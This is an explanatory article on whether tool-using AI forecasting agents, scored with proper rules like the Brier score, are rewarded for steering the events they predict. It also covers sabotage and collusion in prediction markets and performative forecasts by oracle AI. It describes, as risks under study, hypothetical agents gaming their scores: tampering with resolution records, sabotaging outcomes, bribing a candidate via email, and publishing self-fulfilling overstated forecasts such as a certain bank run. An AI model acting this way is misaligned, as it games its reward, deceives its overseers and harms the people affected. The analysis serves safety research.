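# Can forecasting agents that use tools steer the events they predict?

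## How forecasting agents are scored and what they can do

A forecasting agent is an AI system that researches a question about the future and then gives a probability. It works in several steps, using tools such as web search and a code interpreter. Once the outcome is known, a formula scores the probability against it. Researchers use these scores to rank agents and to train them. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) surveys such agents in finance, weather, health, energy and operations.

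The theory behind the scoring formulas assumes that the forecaster cannot affect the event. Under that assumption, honest probabilities earn the best score on average. The assumption may not hold for an agent that can post, trade or send messages, or for one whose forecasts many people read. Such an agent might raise its score by changing the event instead of predicting it better.

### One question, from start to score

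*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of whether the highest temperature in Dallas on 18 April will be between 84 and 85°F. Kalshi, an American exchange where people bet on events, lists similar questions every day for several cities. Its rules for New York are public, so a question about that city is easier to follow to the end. Suppose the question is whether tomorrow's high in Central Park will be 84 or 85°F.

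An agent might handle a question about the high temperature in Central Park much as *Forecast-Dojo* (Ye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instructs its agents to. Forecast-Dojo is a test environment that replays past betting questions together with the news of the time. Its prompt tells the agent to start with the resolution source, meaning the document, sensor, chart or price that decides how the question settles. For Central Park, that was the National Weather Service's daily climate report until August 2026. The agent then searches for weather forecasts, opens the pages that look decisive and finds, for instance, a predicted high of 84°F.

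The agent still has to know how far such predictions miss. Crosier (2026), in *Prediction Markets Beat the Weather Forecast on Tomorrow's High Temperature*, reports that the best public forecast on the morning before had a root-mean-square error of 2.7°F across seven American cities. The agent therefore uses Python to calculate the area under a bell curve centred on 84°F with a standard deviation of 2.7°F. It measures from 83.5 to 85.5 because the contracts run in whole degrees, and submits the result, 0.28, as its probability.

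Kalshi says the climate report usually appears the next morning. If it shows 84 or 85, the event counts as having happened, and the agent scores 0.48 on the scale explained below. If it shows anything else, the agent scores 0.92.

Real agents often do much more work than this. Ye, Wang and colleagues ran 12 models on 230 events. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol started each forecast afresh, it made about 137 search, reading and code calls per forecast, at a cost of $4.45. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 made about 23, at a cost of $2.74.

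### Why the honest probability scores best

The score in the example is the Brier score. Write p for the forecast, and let y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The score is

1 − (p − y)²

so a forecast of certainty that turns out right earns 1, and one that turns out wrong earns 0. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed it for rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau, in a version that runs from 0 for perfect forecasts to 2 for the worst. One minus half of Brier's figure gives the version above.

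Now suppose that the event has a fixed probability q. With probability q the forecaster earns 1 − (p − 1)², and otherwise 1 − p². The expected score is therefore

q[1 − (p − 1)²] + (1 − q)[1 − p²]
= 1 − (p² − 2pq + q)
= 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term contains p, and it is zero exactly when p = q, so the best report is q, with an expected score of 1 − q(1 − q). A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if every other report scores worse on average. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (2021) gives this quadratic rule as an example and notes that there are infinitely many other strictly proper rules.

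In the Central Park case, an agent that believes the probability is 0.28 and reports 0.28 expects a score of about 0.80. Reporting 0.38 would lower its expected score by 0.01, and rounding down to zero would lower it by about 0.08. In Brier's own example, three out of ten days are rainy and the forecaster cannot tell one day from another. Forecasting 0.3 every day scores 0.79 on the scale used here, and forecasting 0.2 scores 0.78. These penalties are small, but they all give the forecaster a reason to be truthful.

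Forecasters cannot reduce the term q(1 − q) by reporting honestly. It is largest, at 0.25, when the event has an even chance of happening, and it approaches zero as q approaches 0 or 1. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, derive the same term and conclude that forecasters who want a good average score should skip questions with probabilities near 50%, even when they know the probability exactly.

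Research is the legitimate way to shrink the term. Suppose an event looks like an even chance, which gives an expected score of 0.75. If a search will show whether a cold front is coming, and the answer will move the agent's forecast to either 0.9 or 0.1, the expected score rises to 0.91. The search improves the agent's knowledge without changing the weather. Ye, Wang and colleagues found that research tools improved the forecasts of all 12 models they tested. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 0.698 to 0.564 on Brier's original scale, where lower is better, though prediction-market prices still beat every model at 0.498. But the formula contains only p and y, so an agent that pushed the probability of an even-chance event to 0.9 and reported 0.9 would also expect a score of 0.91.

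### What the proof takes for granted

The derivation holds q fixed while p varies, which assumes that nothing the forecaster does, including making tool calls and announcing p, affects the probability of the event. If the forecaster's other actions can change q but its report cannot, p = q is still the best report for each value of q, but the forecaster may be able to improve its expected score by changing q. If the report itself changes q, the derivation no longer shows that p = q is the best report, because terms it treated as constant now vary with p.

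Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) point out in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person who asks for the forecast can influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated outright in 1956. The assumption was reasonable for Brier's meteorologists, because rain forecasts do not affect whether it rains. Brier worried instead that forecasters would "hedge" or play the system by picking numbers they did not believe. A proper score addresses that problem, but not other things a forecaster might do, such as influencing the event.

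The assumption must also cover how the result is recorded, because the y in the formula is the recorded result, which can differ from the event itself. Kalshi's New York contract, *NHIGH*, pays out on the maximum temperature that the Weather Service publishes for Central Park and disregards any revision after the contract expires. A faulty reading would still decide the bet even if the Weather Service corrected it a week later. Crosier notes that after 12 August 2026 Kalshi took its settlement figures from a different provider, The Weather Company, which changed the source of y but not the temperature in Central Park.

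A forecaster can interfere with a question by changing the event or by changing its recorded result. Which is easier depends on the question. Nobody can warm Central Park by three degrees, but tampering with a thermometer or the temperature report is much easier. If the question is whether a company will answer an open letter by Friday, changing the event may be easier, since a phone call to the right person could prompt a reply, which would then be recorded. *Outcome-steering* means acting, or choosing a forecast, so as to change the event or its recorded result and thereby score better.

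### What an agent's tools can change

Xu and colleagues describe a forecasting agent by its policy, its possible actions, its tools, its memory and the step that produces the final forecast. They treat agency as a matter of degree, measured mainly by how broad the agent's range of actions is and how far it adapts each action to what it has just observed. The least agentic system is a model whose only action is to give a forecast. An agent's ability to steer events depends less on how many actions it has than on what those actions can affect.

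| Kind of tool | What it can change | A question where that would matter |
|---|---|---|
| Reading: searching, opening pages | Very little; on the live web, search and visitor counts | Which article will draw the most readers this week? |
| Computing: running code in a sealed environment | Nothing outside that environment | None |
| Writing or posting | What the public reads and believes | Will a rumour reach the front pages? |
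| Buying or trading | Prices, stocks, sales rankings | Will a thinly traded share close above $10? |
| Messaging people | What particular people decide | Will the company answer the letter by Friday? |
| The published forecast itself | What its readers expect, and then do | Will the motorway be congested at six? |

Today's research forecasters fall almost entirely within the first two rows. The agents in Forecast-Dojo can search a news archive, read the articles they find and run Python. The environment rejects articles from after the forecast date and runs each script in a fresh interpreter for at most ten seconds. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the same three tools to the agents they train in *AlphaBet*. Because an archive does not record who reads it, these agents don't leave even the small footprint described in the first row. Han and colleagues let their agents search live Google,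 so those agents do leave a faint footprint. None of these three systems lets an agent post, trade or write to anyone.

Consumer agents can take more kinds of action than research forecasters. By 2026 people could buy personal assistants that send email and make purchases through the user's own accounts, and someone might also ask such an assistant for a forecast. Ye, Wang and colleagues tested general-purpose models, so a research forecaster is limited mostly by the tools it is given, and a developer can add more in an afternoon.

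Posting has already moved a prediction market without any AI. Sempere and Lawsen recount how a group called Delphi Analytica published a poll in 2017 that put the singer Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan, 30 percent to 26. The next day, on the betting site PredictIt, the price of a Stabenow win fell from 78 cents to as low as 63 before recovering to 70. How much a forecaster can influence an outcome with a tool like this depends on the question. Posting the poll was a way to change the answer to a question about that day's price, but probably not to one about who would win the seat more than a year later.

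The last row of the table applies even to an agent with no tools. Platforms that collect forecasts hope decision-makers will act on them. Sempere and Lawsen give the example of an Ebola outbreak, where different forecasts may provoke different responses and so lead to different numbers of deaths. Boeken and colleagues mention a forecast of heavy traffic that sends drivers onto other roads. Xu and colleagues list this feedback between forecasts and outcomes among the problems the field has yet to handle.

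### Channel, reward and learning

An agent that could change the outcome will not necessarily do so. Whether it will depends on three separate questions, each with a different kind of evidence.

An influence channel is any route by which the forecaster's actions or published forecasts can change the event or its recorded result. Whether one exists depends on the tools and the question, not on the scoring formula. For example, an agent with an email account can influence a company's reply but not Thursday's rainfall. If the answer was fixed before the agent began, as with Forecast-Dojo's replayed questions, the agent cannot change the event, whatever tools it has.

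An objective rewards interference if the expected score is higher with the interference than without it. A pure scoring objective rewards only the accuracy of forecasts and attaches no value to any particular outcome. Interference can still raise the expected score under such an objective, but it can also lower it. For example, an honest forecaster already has an expected score of 0.98 on an event with a probability of 0.02, and raising that probability to 0.5 would reduce the expected score to 0.75.

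*Would training or selection lead a system to use it?* That depends partly on the system's history. Reinforcement learning, the method behind both AlphaBet and FutureWorld, makes the behaviour that preceded high scores more likely. A profitable move gets no such boost if the system never tried it in training or if it never worked there. The system does not have to understand why a move raised its score for training to reinforce it. Han and colleagues treat each search query as an action that training makes more or less likely according to the final score, so a query that helped would become more frequent whether it helped by informing the agent or in some other way.

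Selection also works on results. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, recruits its "superforecasters" from the top 2 percent of forecasters on its open platform, and a high score counts the same however the forecaster got it. Sempere and Lawsen add that platforms do not train human forecasters from scratch. They hire or motivate people who already have their own aims and who can read the rules and work out what is rewarded. A capable language model may be able to do the same. The Forecast-Dojo prompt states that the agent's answer will be graded with a proper scoring rule, so the agent could in principle reason about its score during a single forecast, even without any training towards steering.

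## Scoring a forecaster who can sabotage the outcome

Some companies run internal markets where employees bet on whether a product will ship on time. The engineers who know most about the release date can also delay it. In *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) warn that such a market may reward sabotage, much as a market on terrorist attacks may reward terrorism.

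In their model, forecasters report probabilities for a set of possible outcomes and receive payments that depend on the reports and on what happens. They may also be able to change how likely each outcome is. The *principal* is the person or organisation that asks for the forecast and cares about the outcome (here, the company). Shi and colleagues call a payment scheme *principal-aligned* if it never gives a forecaster a reason to do something that leaves the principal worse off, a condition the Brier score does not meet.

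### What steering is worth

Suppose the company pays an engineer $1,000 times the Brier score of her forecast, and the release has a 60 percent chance of happening on time. If she reports 0.6, she expects a score of 1 − 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.76. Before reporting, she might raise the chance to 0.95 by working through several weekends, or cut it to 0.05 by leaving a bug in the installer. If she then reports the new probability, she expects a score of 0.9525 in both cases, because q(1 − q) is the same for q = 0.95 and q = 0.05. Her expected gain is 0.1925, or $192.50. If she cares only about the score, she will choose whichever option takes less work, which is usually leaving the bug in.

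In general, moving the chance from q to q′ gains her q(1 − q) − q′(1 − q′), and steering benefits her when that gain exceeds its cost. The gain is positive only if q′ is farther from 0.5 than q is. Cutting the chance from 0.6 to 0.5, for example, lowers her expected score to 0.75, and she gains only if she cuts it below 0.4. She can gain at most 0.25, by turning an even chance into a certainty, so a company that pays little for forecasts gives her little incentive to sabotage the outcome.

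She might also forecast first and act later. Once she has reported p, she scores 1 − (1 − p)² if the product ships and 1 − p² if it does not, a difference of 2p − 1. After an honest forecast of 0.4, she scores 0.64 if the product ships and 0.84 if it does not. Even if she had no thought of sabotage when she made the forecast, she now has an incentive to stop the product from shipping.

The risks of sabotage can still be enough to deter it. Overcoming Bias' *Market Sabotage is Rare* points out that stock traders could bet against a firm and then burn down its factory, but almost never do. In 2002 a systems administrator bought options that would pay if PaineWebber's shares fell and planted a logic bomb in the company's computers. He lost money and was caught. Crimes like these carry heavy penalties, though, and an engineer who only works a little slower runs a much smaller risk.

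### Discovery and steering earn the same score

If a release has an even chance of happening, the engineer faces the same choice as the agent with the cold front. She can ask the testing team, whose answer will move her forecast to 0.9 or 0.1, or she can make the release 90 percent likely. Her expected score is the same either way.

Nobody could tell from the score which of these she had done. Checking her calibration would not help either, since events she forecasts at 90 percent happen about 90 percent of the time in both cases.

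Unlike steering, honest research leaves her average belief unchanged. Her estimate is 0.5 before she asks the testing team, and the answer is equally likely to move it to 0.9 or 0.1, so it still averages 0.5 afterwards. If she expected the answer to raise her estimate on average, she should have raised it already. Steering the release to 90 percent moves the average from 0.5 to 0.9.

If an engineer only did research on a hundred such releases, about 50 would ship on time. If she pushed every one towards success, about 90 would, and a company that knew the ordinary rate might notice the difference. But if she helped half of them and sabotaged the other half, about 50 would still ship on time. Her forecasts would be split equally between 0.9 and 0.1, so her record would look exactly like that of an engineer who only did research.

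A scoring rule that rewards research also rewards steering the outcome. *Optimal Scoring Rule Design under Partial Knowledge* (Chen and Yu, 2021) looks for rules that maximise a forecaster's gain from acquiring information that takes effort or money to get, in the worst case among the kinds of information the principal thinks possible. To give the forecaster a reason to ask the testing team, a rule must pay more on average at 0.9 and 0.1 than it pays at 0.5. That average can't exceed the larger of the two payments, so a forecaster who can bring about the better-paid result gains at least as much as one who finds out which result is coming. No proper scoring rule avoids this, although the designer can choose which result the forecaster gains more by bringing about.

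### Adding a bonus for the good outcome

Suppose the company adds one point if the product ships and nothing if it does not, so that the score becomes

1 − (p − y)² + y

The extra term does not contain p, so the best report is still p = q. The best expected score becomes 1 − q(1 − q) + q = 1 + q².

| Chance that the product ships | Best expected Brier score | Best expected score with the bonus |
|---|---|---|
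| 0.05 | 0.9525 | 1.0025 |
| 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
| 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.36 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.81 |
| 0.95 | 0.9525 | 1.9025 |

Sabotage can no longer raise the expected score, because 1 + q² falls as q falls. An engineer who cut the chance from 0.6 to 0.05 would lose 0.3575 instead of gaining 0.1925. Sabotaging the outcome after she forecasts does not help her either, since success now scores 2p more than failure, and 2p is never negative.

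The bonus does not change the reward for research. If she starts at an even chance, the testing team's answer moves her expected score to either 1.81 or 1.01. These average 1.41, so she still gains 0.16 on average. The gain is the same because the bonus adds her average belief to the expected score, and research does not change that average.

One point is the smallest bonus that removes the incentive for sabotage at every probability of success. With a bonus of half a point, for example, the engineer would expect 0.96 points from a release with a 40 percent chance of success, but she would get 1 point by making sure it failed.

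The bonus raises the company's expected payment to the engineer on the 60 percent release from $760 to $1,360. It also means she is no longer paid only for accuracy, but also for a particular outcome. Raising the chance of release from 0.6 to 0.95 now gains her 0.5425 instead of 0.1925. A company that wants its product out may welcome that, unless she raises the chance by shipping something broken. The bonus depends on y, the recorded result, so she would also collect it if she got somebody to log a release that never took place.

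The repair also requires the principal to know which outcome it wants. Shi and colleagues extend their analysis to cases where the principal's preferences are uncertain and where forecasters can take only certain actions. But on many questions, such as who will win an election, the person asking would be alarmed to learn that the forecaster had a stake in one answer.

### Which rules never reward sabotage

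Shi and colleagues characterise all the proper scoring rules that are principal-aligned. For a yes-or-no event where the principal wants a yes, the condition is short. Write G(q) for the best expected score when the event has probability q. By a theorem of the statistician Leonard Savage, the smooth proper rules for such an event are those that can be written as

S(p, y) = G(p) + (y − p)G′(p)

where G is convex, meaning that it curves upwards, and G′ is its slope. A forecaster who has reported p earns G′(p) more if the event happens than if it does not. The rule is principal-aligned exactly when G never slopes downwards. In that case lowering q cannot raise the best expected score, and no report leaves the forecaster hoping for failure. The slope for the Brier score is 2q − 1, which is negative below 0.5. The bonus raises it to 2q.

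*Predicting Your Own Effort* (Bacon, Chen and colleagues, 2012) applies Savage's theorem to forecasts of how long a task will take. A worker shares what she knows with a manager, the manager predicts the completion time, and the worker then decides whether to work at full speed or more slowly. In the first payment scheme the paper considers, the manager loses the square of the prediction error, and the worker earns twice the predicted time minus the actual time. This rewards the worker for finishing quickly, but also for hiding good news, because a short prediction lowers her pay. The two can do better still by colluding. The manager predicts a late date and the worker delays finishing until exactly then, which gives the manager a perfect score.

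Their solution is to give both people scores that are proper for the average completion time. The worker's score must never rise as the task takes longer. Nor may the sum of the two scores, which removes the profit from collusion. For a task that can take at most ten days, one scheme that fits their conditions pays each of them

(10 − x)² − (x − f)²

where f is the forecast and x the actual time in days. After a forecast of five days, finishing on day five earns 25 and finishing on day four earns 36 − 1, or 35. Under a plain squared-error score the early finish would cost them a point. Bacon and colleagues say that one could also derive their characterisation by generalising the result of Shi and colleagues and choosing a suitable utility for the principal.

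### The bill for many forecasters

A principal-aligned mechanism can also cost a company more when it has several engineers forecasting. Shi and colleagues show that with n forecasters, any such mechanism will in the worst case cost the principal on the order of n times as much as a mechanism that is not principal-aligned.

The cheap alternative is a *market scoring rule*, invented by the economist Robin Hanson. Forecasters report in turn, and each one earns their report's score minus the previous report's score. When these payments are added up, the intermediate scores cancel, leaving the last score minus the opening one. If the market opens at 0.5, the opening score is 0.75 whatever the outcome, and the last score is at most 1, so the company never pays more than 0.25 points in total, however many forecasters it has.

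This saving restores the incentive for sabotage and often makes it stronger. A forecaster who lowers the estimate from p′ to p earns 2(p′ − p) more if the product fails than if it ships. Suppose the estimate stands at 0.9. An engineer who makes success certain and reports 1 earns 0.01, while one who makes failure certain and reports 0 earns 0.81. Under the plain Brier score, both would have earned the same. In a comment on the LessWrong post *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules*, a reader imagines an AI predictor that bribes the favourite in a presidential race to drop out and bets on the rival. The reply is that predictive models can by default only make predictions, but an agent with an email account and a way to pay can do more.

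Adding the outcome bonus to the market's scoring rule would have no effect, because the bonus cancels when the company subtracts the previous score. The company has to pay the bonus to each forecaster separately.

For a yes-or-no event, a short argument shows why no cleverer scheme avoids this. The argument needs a measure of how strongly a rule encourages careful forecasting. In Shi and colleagues' *Erratum* (2009) to their paper, a rule provides incentive c if no fixed "dummy" report guarantees the forecaster an expected payment within c of the best she could get. The argument also assumes that an honest forecaster never expects to lose money, since otherwise she might refuse to take part.

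An engineer who always reports that the product will certainly fail never loses money. If it does fail, she earns what an honest forecaster sure of failure would earn, which is at least zero. If it ships, she earns at least that much, because a principal-aligned rule cannot pay her more for failure than for success. For honesty to beat this dummy report by c at some probability, an honest forecaster must therefore expect to earn at least c at that probability. Since G never slopes downwards, an honest forecaster must also earn at least c when success is certain.

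The same holds for every forecaster, so if all n correctly report 100 percent and the product ships, the company owes at least n times c. A Brier-based market provides an incentive of 0.25, because any fixed report is at least 0.5 away from some possible probability and the expected loss is the square of that distance. To give 20 engineers the same incentive without rewarding sabotage, the company must be ready to pay at least 5 points, compared with at most 0.25 for the market. Paying each engineer the score with the bonus, less one point, would meet both requirements for at most 20 points, so the amount the company must be ready to pay grows in proportion to the number of forecasters.

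Excess reward may matter much less to a developer training AI forecasters than overpaying staff does to a company, because the reward is only a number. But training would still reward the forecasters for the outcome as well as the forecast.

### Traders who also decide the result

*Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2007) finds that when optimists push a project forward and pessimists hold it back, their efforts usually fail to cancel, so their manipulation changes the project's chance of success. In the model, each trader can shift the log-odds of success, log(q/(1 − q)), towards the outcome they have bet on, at a cost that rises more and more steeply with the size of the shift.

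In the example with two equally cautious traders, the one whose belief is closer to 0.5 pushes harder, because a given shift in log-odds changes the probability most near 0.5. This trader is the optimist when the market price is below 0.5, so the project becomes more likely to succeed, and the pessimist when the price is above 0.5, so it becomes less likely to succeed. Together, the traders move the project towards an even chance, whereas a lone forecaster with a Brier score would push it towards certainty. Both traders also spend effort undoing each other's work.

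Traders can also cooperate without speaking. Chakraborty and Das, in *Trading On A Rigged Game* (2016), study two people, Alice and Bob, who bet on a result and then jointly produce it. Each receives a private signal of 0 or 1, such as whether they can finish their share of the work on time. Alice trades once, then Bob does, in a market that opens at 0.5 and pays by a market scoring rule. Bob may miss his turn to trade, with a probability that Alice knows. Each then casts a "vote" of 0 or 1, which represents whether they do the work, and the result is the average of the two votes. If Bob has not traded, he votes according to his signal.

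Once Alice has moved the price above 0.5, her best vote is 1, whatever her signal was. Bob knows this because he can see her price, p. Under the quadratic rule, the market version of the Brier score, he can vote 1 as well, which makes the result 1, and earn (1 − p)² by moving the price to 1. Or he can vote 0, which makes the result 0.5, and earn (p − 0.5)² by moving the price back to 0.5. Voting 1 earns him more as long as p is below 0.75. *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly* (Chakraborty and Das, 2014), a shorter treatment of the same game, gives the corresponding limits as 0.8 for the logarithmic rule and 0.7275 for the spherical rule.

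Alice can therefore secure Bob's cooperation by stopping at 0.75. He pushes the price to 1, both vote 1, and they take the largest possible profit from the market, 0.1875 for her and 0.0625 for him. The final forecast is perfect but contains no information about Bob's signal, and Alice's opening price shows only which vote she thought his signal was more likely to favour.

Alice does better by giving an honest estimate of the result only if Bob is very unlikely to trade. An observer can then usually work out her signal from her price. When Alice thinks there is a 75 percent chance that Bob's signal is 1, the chance that he stays away must exceed 95.4 percent for her to give an honest estimate, so a 5 percent chance that he trades is enough to make her choose the collusive price. Under the logarithmic rule, this threshold can be as low as 80 percent, so the choice of scoring rule affects how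 easily collusion starts.

In the model, Alice and Bob each determine half of the result, which is close to a worst case. Chakraborty and Das expect incentives to manipulate the result to be weak when each participant has only a small effect on it. They also sketch a version in which people who do not trade vote too. This version still has both informative and uninformative equilibria, but Bob's behaviour depends on his signal.

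### When acting has a cost of its own

Voting either way takes Alice and Bob no effort in that game. Employees usually find one course of action harder than another, and employers pay them to take the harder one. *Incentive compatibility in prediction markets* (Di, Dimitrov and He, 2019) includes both the effort and the pay. In its model, Alice and Bob share a project that lasts several weeks. Each week they choose how hard to work and then update a market on whether the project will succeed. The chance of success depends on their total effort, weighted by each person's influence.

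Di and colleagues analyze a two-week case under the quadratic rule. If effort has a net cost, both people slack off and forecast honestly. If it has a net reward, because the employer pays enough for it, both work hard and forecast honestly, and this result also holds over four weeks. In either case, they behave as they would without the market. If effort has neither a net cost nor a net reward, they may slack off or misreport.

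Alice assumes in her last report that Bob will make half an effort in the final week. He can surprise her by working hard or by loafing, and the market pays him equally for either surprise unless the price is already near zero. The same symmetry made 0.95 and 0.05 equally attractive to the engineer. When the payments are equal, Bob loafs because it takes less effort.

The proof for costly effort requires the cost to exceed a minimum. If Alice and Bob have equal influence, a full week's effort must cost each of them more than 1/8 of a point, on a scale where a single forecast scores between −1 and 1. Di and colleagues consider this requirement mild and are more concerned about other assumptions, including that both people are neutral towards risk, that both find effort costly or both find it rewarding, and that each uses a simplified method to infer what the other has done. The model also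 assumes that the employer rewards effort at the end of every week, but real managers may take longer to notice slacking. Di and colleagues recommend laboratory or field experiments to test whether costs keep forecasters honest.

The protection in this model comes from wages and fatigue, which are unrelated to the forecast. An AI agent trained only on its forecasting score has neither. Unless its developer penalises its actions, for example by deducting points for each message or purchase, it is like an Alice or Bob who neither gains nor loses anything from effort itself. Di and colleagues find no guarantee of good behaviour in that case.

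## A published forecast that changes the event

A forecaster that cannot delay a release or vote on a result can still change an event if people read its forecast and act on it. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) studies a forecaster whose only influence is the number it publishes. The paper is concerned with "oracle" AI, a proposed kind of safe system that makes predictions but pursues no goals of its own. It shows that training an oracle with a proper scoring rule, which seems a natural choice, can reward it for steering events and for misreporting them.

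### From forecast to probability

Oesterheld and colleagues describe the readers' reaction with a function f. If the forecaster publishes a probability p, the event has probability f(p). The forecaster knows f and the principal does not. If nobody reacts, f is constant, which is the case the classical theory covers.

A *fixed point* is a forecast p for which f(p) = p, so it equals the true probability of the event once people have read it. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because readers can rely on such a forecast when they act. A continuous f always has at least one fixed point, and exactly one if its slope stays below some number less than 1.

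Suppose a popular website forecasts whether a crowdfunding campaign will reach its target. People prefer to back campaigns that look likely to succeed, so publishing a forecast of p makes the chance of success 0.3 + 0.5p. The only fixed point, where the forecast equals the chance of success after publication, is 0.6.

| Published forecast | Chance of success afterwards | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
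| 0 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| 0.6 | 0.60 | 0.76 |
| 0.8 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The expected score is 0.7 + 0.1p, so a forecast of 100 percent scores best. The honest forecast of 60 percent loses 0.24 points, all because the outcome is uncertain. A forecast of 100 percent raises the campaign's chance of success to 80 percent, which reduces the loss from uncertainty to 0.16, and it loses another 0.04 for overstating that chance.

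Unlike the engineer who sabotaged releases, this forecaster is not perfectly calibrated. One in five of the campaigns it forecasts as certain to succeed will fail, and anyone who compares its forecasts with the outcomes will notice.

### Why the honest forecast rarely scores best

In the notation of the previous section, G(p) is the best expected score when the event has probability p. The expected score for publishing p is then

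G(p) + (f(p) − p)G′(p)

and a small increase in p changes it at the rate

G″(p)(f(p) − p) + f′(p)G′(p)

The part with G″ rewards accuracy by pulling the forecast towards the probability it produces, and the part with f′ rewards steering. At a fixed point the accuracy part is zero, so the forecaster gains by moving away from it unless the steering part is also zero. The steering part is zero only where f or G is flat, and for the Brier score G is flat only at 0.5. In the crowdfunding example, the steering part at 0.6 is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which is the rate at which the scores in the table rise.

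No other strictly proper rule avoids the problem. For any such rule and any fixed point strictly between 0 and 1, Oesterheld and colleagues construct an f that has no other fixed point but gives some other forecast a higher score. Their proof starts with f(p) = p, where the event's probability always equals the forecast and each forecast's expected score is G(p). Because G is strictly convex, some forecast scores higher than the chosen point. They then shift f(p) slightly towards the chosen point, which makes it the only fixed point. A small enough shift barely changes the scores, so the other forecast still scores higher.

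These cases are not rare. If we choose f at random from a broad class of smooth functions, there is zero probability that a forecast strictly between 0 and 1 is both a fixed point and the best report.

### How large the error can be

For the Brier score, a best report between 0 and 1 satisfies

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½)

If L is the steepest slope of f, the forecast can therefore miss the resulting probability by at most L/2. If L is below 1, the forecast is also within L/(2(1 − L)) of the fixed point. In the crowdfunding example, L = 0.5, so these limits are 0.25 and 0.5. The actual distances are 0.2 and 0.4. The logarithmic rule has a tighter limit on the miss, about 0.22L.

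Oesterheld and colleagues checked these limits numerically for straight-line functions with slopes between 0 and 1. For slopes up to 0.5, the worst cases reached the limits exactly. For steeper slopes the error fell, because f came close to making every forecast true.

They also generated 1,000 random linear functions for questions with five possible outcomes, and 948 of the runs finished within the two-minute time limit. The Euclidean distance between the best report and the resulting probabilities averaged 0.100, and it exceeded 0.138 in a quarter of the runs. The error depended somewhat more on how uneven the honest probabilities were than on how strongly the forecast influenced them. Large errors were common among these random functions, but real audiences may not resemble them.

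For a yes-or-no event, a principal who knows a limit on L can choose a rule that keeps the error as small as she likes. One such rule has G′(p) = e^(Kp), which limits the error to L/K. In the crowdfunding example, K = 50 would keep the forecast within 0.01 of the resulting probability. But the same small misreport would then lower the expected score roughly 4,000 times as much near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. Oesterheld and colleagues warn that an AI trained on such a rule may forecast poorly near 1/2, and they prove that under every rule with this kind of accuracy, the penalty for misreporting varies in a similar way. For three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

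Even the exponential rule does not stop steering. Its G always slopes upwards, so a forecaster with several fixed points to choose from prefers the one that makes the event most likely. This preference suits only a principal who wants the event to happen, as in Shi and colleagues' analysis.

### An honest forecast of a bank run

A fixed point can be accurate and still be a disaster. Oesterheld and colleagues imagine a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, while its readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money. The probability of a run is

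f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

which has fixed points at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Publishing 0.1 leaves the bank fairly safe, and publishing 0.9 probably ruins it, but both forecasts are honest and both have an expected Brier score of 0.91. A forecaster that had to be honest would have no reason to prefer the safer one. It would avoid 0.6, which scores only 0.76, because a convex G never makes a fixed point between two others the best of the three.

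If the forecaster can also misreport, it gets its highest expected score by announcing that a run is certain. The probability of a run and the forecaster's expected score then both become 0.946. Forecasts that a run is unlikely score at most about 0.92.

### Training that ends at a fixed point

A forecaster exploits its audience only if it accounts for the effect of its forecast. Several training methods adjust the forecast while treating the outcomes as given, which removes the steering part of the formula and keeps the accuracy part. Under suitable conditions, these methods lead to fixed points.

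The simplest method is repeated retraining, in which the developer publishes a forecast, sees how often the event happens, and fits the next forecast to that rate. In the crowdfunding example, a forecast of 0.2 leads to a success rate of 0.4, so the next forecasts are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.55, approaching 0.6. Training on one outcome at a time can have the same effect. Under the Brier score, each update moves the forecast p towards the observed outcome y in proportion to y − p. The average of y − p is f(p) − p, which is zero at a fixed point.

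*No-regret learning* compares the forecaster's score with what better forecasts would have scored on the same outcomes. A forecaster who forecasts 1 for every campaign scores 0.80 on average, but a forecast of 0.8 would have scored 0.84, so the regret is 0.04 per question. A forecaster who forecasts 0.6 scores lower but has zero regret. Oesterheld and colleagues prove, under some conditions on f and the scores, that average regret approaches zero over time if and only if the average forecasting error does.

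Prediction markets can also come close to a fixed point if every trader holds a small share of the capital. In the model, each trader earns a proper score, and the public reacts to the average of their forecasts, weighted by capital, so a trader with 1 percent of the capital has 1 percent of the influence. With the Brier score and L = 0.5, that trader's forecast differs from the resulting probability by at most 0.0025. A trader with a large share can still move the market price away from the truth. The model also leaves out traders who can act on the event directly, like the engineers in a company market.

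Reinforcement learning can bring back the steering part. If a policy-gradient method, a common form of reinforcement learning, tries forecasts of 0.6 and 0.9 on many crowdfunding campaigns, they get average scores of 0.76 and 0.79, so the method moves towards 0.9 and eventually towards 1. This happens only if its forecasts reach readers during training. Oesterheld and colleagues add that a search over learning algorithms can have the same effect if it keeps the algorithm with the highest total score.

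Methods that lead to fixed points can lead to bad ones. If the newspaper repeatedly retrains its bank forecast, a forecast that starts at 0.59 moves to 0.1, while one that starts at 0.61 moves to 0.9. The bank's survival then depends on an arbitrary starting point, although the training does not favour the bank's failure. Oesterheld and colleagues consider this safer than selecting the fixed point to optimise the score, and suggest using such forecasters where the only fixed point is a desirable one. They also caution that, on new questions, a trained model may pursue a different objective from the one its training rewarded.

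### Penalties for lying

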